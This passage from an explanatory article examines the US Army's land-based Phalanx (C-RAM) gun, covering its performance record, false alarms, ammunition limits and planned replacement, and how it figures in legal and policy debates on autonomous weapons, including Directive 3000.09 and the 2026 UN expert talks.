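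Little data on the gun's performance is public, and manufacturers have released it selectively. In December 2010 Raytheon announced that a truck-mounted version had destroyed nine inert mortar rounds in a demonstration. The company said it had met or exceeded every objective, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many rounds the testers launched.

The Taiwan episode appears to contradict Bloodsworth's account. Defense Industry Daily reported in September 2020 that Taiwan had dropped its purchase of three guns after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation data existed. The claim deserves some caution because the trade site doesn't name its source and no official Taiwanese or American document is available to support it.

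If the report is accurate despite years of testing, the Pentagon may have meant that no formal evaluation existed, or none that it could share. Another possible explanation is that the Army had tested the land version mainly against rockets and mortar rounds, while Taiwan's 2018 tender called for a weapon that could stop subsonic missiles and drones. The Army's results would have been of little use to Taiwan in judging how well the gun could defend an airfield from cruise missiles. Taiwan's military instead asked a local institute to adapt naval Phalanx guns that the military already owned.

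### False alarms and falling debris

Much of the record comes from the Army and its contractors, who had little reason to publicise accidents, so it is not enough to establish whether the gun has ever misfired or accidentally fired on its own side.

Former commanders have talked openly about false alarms. McIntire told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance that they occurred early on and that engineers worked to eliminate them by getting the radars to work together. Shank recalled a large number at first, and said crews learned where attackers usually fired from and prepared to engage manually instead of waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack. This saved time but removed a check against false tracks, so having a human in the loop could raise the risk of firing on a false track as well as lower it.

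Shank said senior leaders always asked what happened when the gun's bullets came down, and crews could answer that the rounds self-destructed. But wreckage from the target can still fall on people. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded at least two people injured by debris from an intercepted drone in Baghdad on 30 March 2026. A police official attributed the interception to Iraqi air defences, while a local Facebook account attributed it to the US embassy's defences. Airwars graded the incident "contested" and did not identify the weapon as the land-based Phalanx.

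A drone shot down over a city can injure people no matter which weapon hits it. Shooting it down may still be the better choice, but the debris may endanger civilians outside the base.

### Ammunition, upkeep and drones

Shank said a standard engagement uses 250 to 500 rounds, so a full magazine lasts for three to six engagements. If an attack targets an area that only one or two guns defend, the other guns on the base don't fire, however many there are. McIntire and Shank both had to explain to leaders why a gun hadn't fired at a rocket passing overhead.

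Guns were also scarce. The Army took some from ships and diverted others before the Navy could install them, according to Lennox. McIntire's task force covered 17 bases, so most relied on alarms and concrete. Lennox said the guns began to break down in Iraq because the improvised programme had no established supply of spare parts or mechanics. Civilians, often retired sailors with Phalanx experience, helped operate and maintain the guns, according to StrategyPage.

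Large salvos are a problem for much more expensive defences too. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) cites an anonymous US official who said Iran had got past American defences by mixing drones with advanced ballistic missiles. The land-based Phalanx isn't meant to stop ballistic missiles, but several drones arriving together could exhaust its ammunition or reach the base while it was firing at another target.

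Drones also undermine one of the gun's main safeguards, which is that its targets follow a predictable path. A drone that seems likely to miss may change course. It may also be harder to distinguish from a small aircraft with people on board. The two drones shot down on 17 March show that the gun can hit such targets, but its record against mortar rounds is little evidence of how well crews and software can identify drones.

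### The planned replacement

The Army regarded the land-based Phalanx as an interim solution from the start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System* (2024). Congress later pushed the Army to buy Iron Dome, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets with missiles. The Army had trouble connecting the first two batteries to its command network and began developing a new launcher instead.

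In 2021 the company Dynetics won a contract for 16 prototype launchers and 60 interceptors. The Army expected a combat-ready battery by late fiscal 2023, but by March 2024 it had moved operational testing from fiscal 2025 to 2026. It was then also developing a 300-kilowatt laser and a microwave weapon for swarms of small drones.

The launcher, now called Enduring Shield, can fire the AIM-9X Sidewinder missile. Trevithick reported in September 2026 that this combination already gave the Army its first medium-range air defence in decades (*One Of These Missiles Is Set To Be The Army's Next Mid-Tier*). The Army was still choosing a second missile, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Unveils IFPC Second Interceptor Design* covers one of the competing designs.

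Enduring Shield may not replace the gun against rockets, artillery and mortars. The programme's requirements include those targets, but missiles make more economic sense against cruise missiles and large drones. Misbar puts the cost of a gun interception at a few thousand dollars, compared with hundreds of thousands for some interceptor missiles. The gun, which the Army adopted as an interim solution, had been in service for almost 21 years when it shot down drones over the Baghdad embassy in March 2026.

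## How the system is used in arguments about autonomous weapons

Some writers cite the land-based Phalanx as proof that people can supervise a very fast weapon, and others as a warning that they can't. Writers also disagree on whether it is an autonomous weapon, because the usual definitions use different criteria.

### Automatic or autonomous

In its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". The report discusses the naval Phalanx and C-RAM by name, although it uses "C-RAM" to mean the gun. It classes both as "automatic weapons defense systems", along with Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's Mantis, a set of 35 mm guns for protecting bases. The group considered these weapons a step towards autonomy but not fully autonomous.

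Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine runs through a programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous machine also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. By this test, the gun is close to automatic when it fires at mortar rounds, whose paths follow from simple physics, but it is harder to classify when it fires at drones over a city.

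Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person oversees it but has so little control that they are effectively out of the loop. It quotes Singer's claim that the operator has half a second to veto the gun. If Singer was right, the gun arguably belonged among the weapons the group wanted to ban, but the group asked only for further study of such defences.

Two days after the group's call for a ban, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person supervises it and can override it. The land-based Phalanx has a mode that works this way, so it meets the definition even though crews in Baghdad apparently gave the order to fire.

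In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out that people use "autonomy" to mean three things: how much a person controls the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. This distinction offers a way to reconcile the two classifications, because Sharkey's test mostly concerns complexity, while the directive's concerns control. A simple machine can therefore be fully autonomous in the directive's sense. For example, a land mine is much simpler than Phalanx, but nobody decides when it goes off.

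### The exemption for defending a base

Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. The 2023 revision kept this exemption, reworded the limit on targets and added a separate exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles.

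| Condition | 2012 text | 2023 text | Land-based Phalanx on a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Anything except humans | "Materiel" | Rockets, mortar rounds and drones qualify |
| Attack | Time-critical or saturation | Same | Qualifies |
| What the weapon defends | Crewed bases, from a fixed position; crewed platforms, from on board | Same, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Qualifies |
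| Supervision | A human can intervene | An operator can intervene | Qualifies on paper; time may be too short |

The gun fits the directive so well that the drafters probably had weapons like it in mind. The fit is weakest on supervision. The directive expects the operator of a supervised weapon to be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An operator can cut short a four-second burst, but might not react in time to save a helicopter that had flown into the line of fire. The automatic aborts and no-engage sectors protect the helicopter better than the operator does.

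The exemption for bases covers only "static" defence, so it less clearly covers a gun defending a moving convoy. Anyone using Raytheon's truck-mounted version this way would have to argue that the gun was protecting the crewed vehicle that carried it.

The exemption also covers more than the gun's usual targets. Both versions of the text restrict which targets the weapon selects, but neither clearly excludes vehicles with people inside. A crewed aircraft is materiel, so a supervised gun that fired at one could still be exempt.

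A weapon that qualifies for the exemption skips only the senior review. It still needs testing and a legal review, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The land-based Phalanx had been in Iraq for seven years when the directive appeared, so the exemption matters more for its successors.

### Decades of accepted use

The argument from precedent starts with how common these weapons are. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised autonomous mode. These systems protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for a person to respond to. The count covers a class of weapon, and the argument doesn't depend on Phalanx in particular.

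They concluded that any definition of "autonomous weapon" that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people are worried about what future weapons might do. A defender of autonomy can go further and argue that if dozens of armed forces have lawfully used human-supervised, machine-speed defences for decades, speed and automation alone can't make a weapon unacceptable.

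The count shows how many countries had the mode, but not how many had switched it on in combat. In Baghdad, the Army's gun could fire autonomously, but the Army seems to have kept a person in the loop. Scharre and Horowitz deliberately left legal and moral questions for later papers, so their survey can't show that anyone had settled those questions.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, doubt that governments ever accepted these weapons in the sense the argument from precedent needs. In their view, air defences became normal through use, without policymakers openly stating what role a human operator should have. International talks on autonomous weapons began only in 2014, long after the practice was established. The land-based Phalanx fits this history. It went from an urgent request to a base in Iraq in eleven months, which left little time for public debate about machines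 and the use of force.

But that debate has since taken place, and critics have largely tolerated weapons that shoot down munitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has campaigned for strict limits on autonomous weapons, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow them to attack objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, because these are much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. The paper does not name any particular weapon.

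The ICRC's position partly supports the argument from precedent but also limits it. The ICRC tolerates this use because of what the weapon shoots at, so the same reason doesn't apply to a fast autonomous weapon with a different kind of target.

### How a small human role became normal

Bode and Watts also make a more worrying argument from the same history. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and found that, as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. The operator's remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex", because they have little to do, yet must notice when a fast and complicated system is wrong.

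Bode and Watts call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses. In a given engagement, the operator may have too little time or information to think about the decision. Over the years, people have also come to expect less of human control. Bode and Watts argue that this has created an unspoken norm about what is appropriate, which could undermine any treaty that requires meaningful human control.

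They set three conditions for such control. Operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, they need to understand the situation around them, and they need to be able to question the system's output instead of simply trusting it. A trained C-RAM crew could meet the first two conditions, but a fast rocket leaves little time for the third.

The evidence for the argument is less direct than the number of systems suggests. For their detailed study, Bode and Watts chose four systems that had been involved in disasters:

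- the system that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988
- the one that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014
- the one that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in Iran in 2020
- Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft.

All four systems fire missiles at aircraft, so they are only loosely comparable to the gun. The cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often, because the systems were chosen for having failed.

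It is difficult to test whether an unstated norm has spread. Directive 3000.09 provides mixed evidence. The United States wrote the practice into the 2012 text, so the norm was no longer unspoken there. The 2023 text extended similar treatment to weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles. This is the kind of gradual extension that Bode and Watts warn about, but it doesn't prove that experience with air defences caused the change.

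Defenders of the gun can reply that a slower human decision would often come too late, and that people have already limited what the gun can shoot at. The argument about time largely holds for a fast rocket, but with a mortar round the crew usually has time to check the airspace properly. Commanders also have an alternative to shooting, since most bases with C-RAM managed without a gun. Using one is therefore a choice to accept less time to deliberate in return for extra protection, which may well be a good trade.

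The disagreement is over whether decisions made before an attack count as control over the shots fired during it. Bode and Watts regard as decisive the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use. Advance decisions can provide most of the control when targets are as predictable as mortar rounds, but much less when the main danger is mistaking an airliner for a fighter.

### Weapons that hunt people or vehicles

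The gun's usefulness as a precedent also depends on how closely another weapon resembles it. Human Rights Watch thought weapons like Phalanx seemed less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary, defensive and designed to destroy munitions. It was more concerned about armed robots, especially mobile ones, that could target people.

One of its examples shows that the most important of these differences is whether the weapon targets people. In 2010 South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots for testing along its border with North Korea. Like the land-based Phalanx, the SGR-1 stays in one place and defends a fixed area. But it uses heat and motion sensors to find people, up to two miles away in daylight, and has a machine gun and a grenade launcher. It needed a human command to fire, although an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. In that mode, it would fall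 outside the directive's exemption because its targets are human, even though it is fixed and defensive.

The ICRC's paper explains that the type of target matters because some targets can become unlawful to attack. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a bus that carried troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. A weapon that attacks people or ordinary vehicles has to deal with such changes, while one that attacks mortar rounds in flight does not. The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

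C-RAM's technology may also differ from that of weapons that target people. Engineers can check its predictions of where a shell will land against recorded flights. Deciding whether a person is a fighter is a different problem, so accurate shell predictions are weak evidence that a machine could do it.

That gap was part of a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the Pentagon pressed it to change them. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive said the most advanced AI systems weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Varella, who works for a disarmament group, doesn't mention Phalanx or C-RAM. The gun's record couldn't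 have been used to answer Anthropic's objection, because the gun is a narrow system built for one task.

OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to Varella, the agreement bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not human control, so this restriction may rule out less than it appears to.

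The contrast between the gun and weapons that target people is less clear than it was in 2005, because the gun now also shoots at drones, including in central Baghdad. Human Rights Watch had already warned in 2012 that debris from a successful interception could hurt civilians in populated areas. Drones also complicate the ICRC's test, because a purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, while a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade is arguably military only by use and may look the same on radar as a civilian drone.

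These changes make it harder to argue that the gun is a simple case, but they don't make it a better precedent for weapons that search for and attack people.

### Defensive systems in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts does the detailed work and can adopt a text only if nobody objects. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that whether to include existing defensive systems has been one of the group's controversial points.

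The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but did not name any. It also specified that a weapon used only to destroy objects could still count as a lethal autonomous weapon, so shooting at shells instead of people was not enough for an exemption.

Several of the draft's safeguards closely match how the Army already used the land-based Phalanx. The draft asked states to limit the types of target, the area and the number of engagements, and to ensure people could deactivate the weapon in time. It also proposed keeping such weapons within a defined perimeter and using them only against military objects. C-RAM crews worked with a defended area, preset target criteria and a hold-fire safety. The draft also called for measures against automation bias, which the Army would find harder to demonstrate.

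The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Its definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly results, without intervention by the operator. Aurel Sari analyses the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

In den Bosch said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The group had considered proposals to define systems by function or purpose but had not adopted them. They would have been the easiest way to exclude a weapon designed to stop mortar rounds.

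He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a general class within which the system chooses targets. Incoming mortar rounds are a general class, so the land-based Phalanx in automatic mode probably falls within the definition if it can engage a target with deadly results. It seems likely that it can, since it shares nearly all of its mount with a naval gun built to shoot at aircraft as well as missiles. Neither the definition nor the chair's explanation names Phalanx or C-RAM, and governments could still argue that the system falls outside the definition.

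The wording may also affect the rest of the C-RAM network. Earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers those "operating together". Sari warns that this could bring in sensors that a weapon doesn't need in order to fire. The land-based Phalanx can find targets with its own radar, so the earlier drafts might not have covered a Firefinder radar elsewhere on the base. Under the final text, that radar could count as part of the weapon system and need a legal review. This could affect Britain and Australia, which are both customers for the gun and belong to the treaty that requires such reviews.

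Falling within the definition wouldn't make the gun illegal. The report sets conditions for using autonomous weapons, including human judgement and control, and the gun could probably meet many of them. Turkey recorded its view that the text allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection". That reading would suit most users of air-defence guns.

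The negotiations also weakened one of the clearest distinctions between the gun and more controversial weapons. By August 2026 the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored. The gun would easily have met it when firing at shells and rockets, while many weapons designed to seek out vehicles or people would not.

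Governments disagreed about what to do with the report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it didn't reflect all the group's progress. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Varella reported that the United States had already rejected the phrase "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

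The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. A campaign coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to Turkey's statement, the definition leaves room for "future understandings", so a government that wants to exclude air-defence guns can raise the matter again during the drafting.
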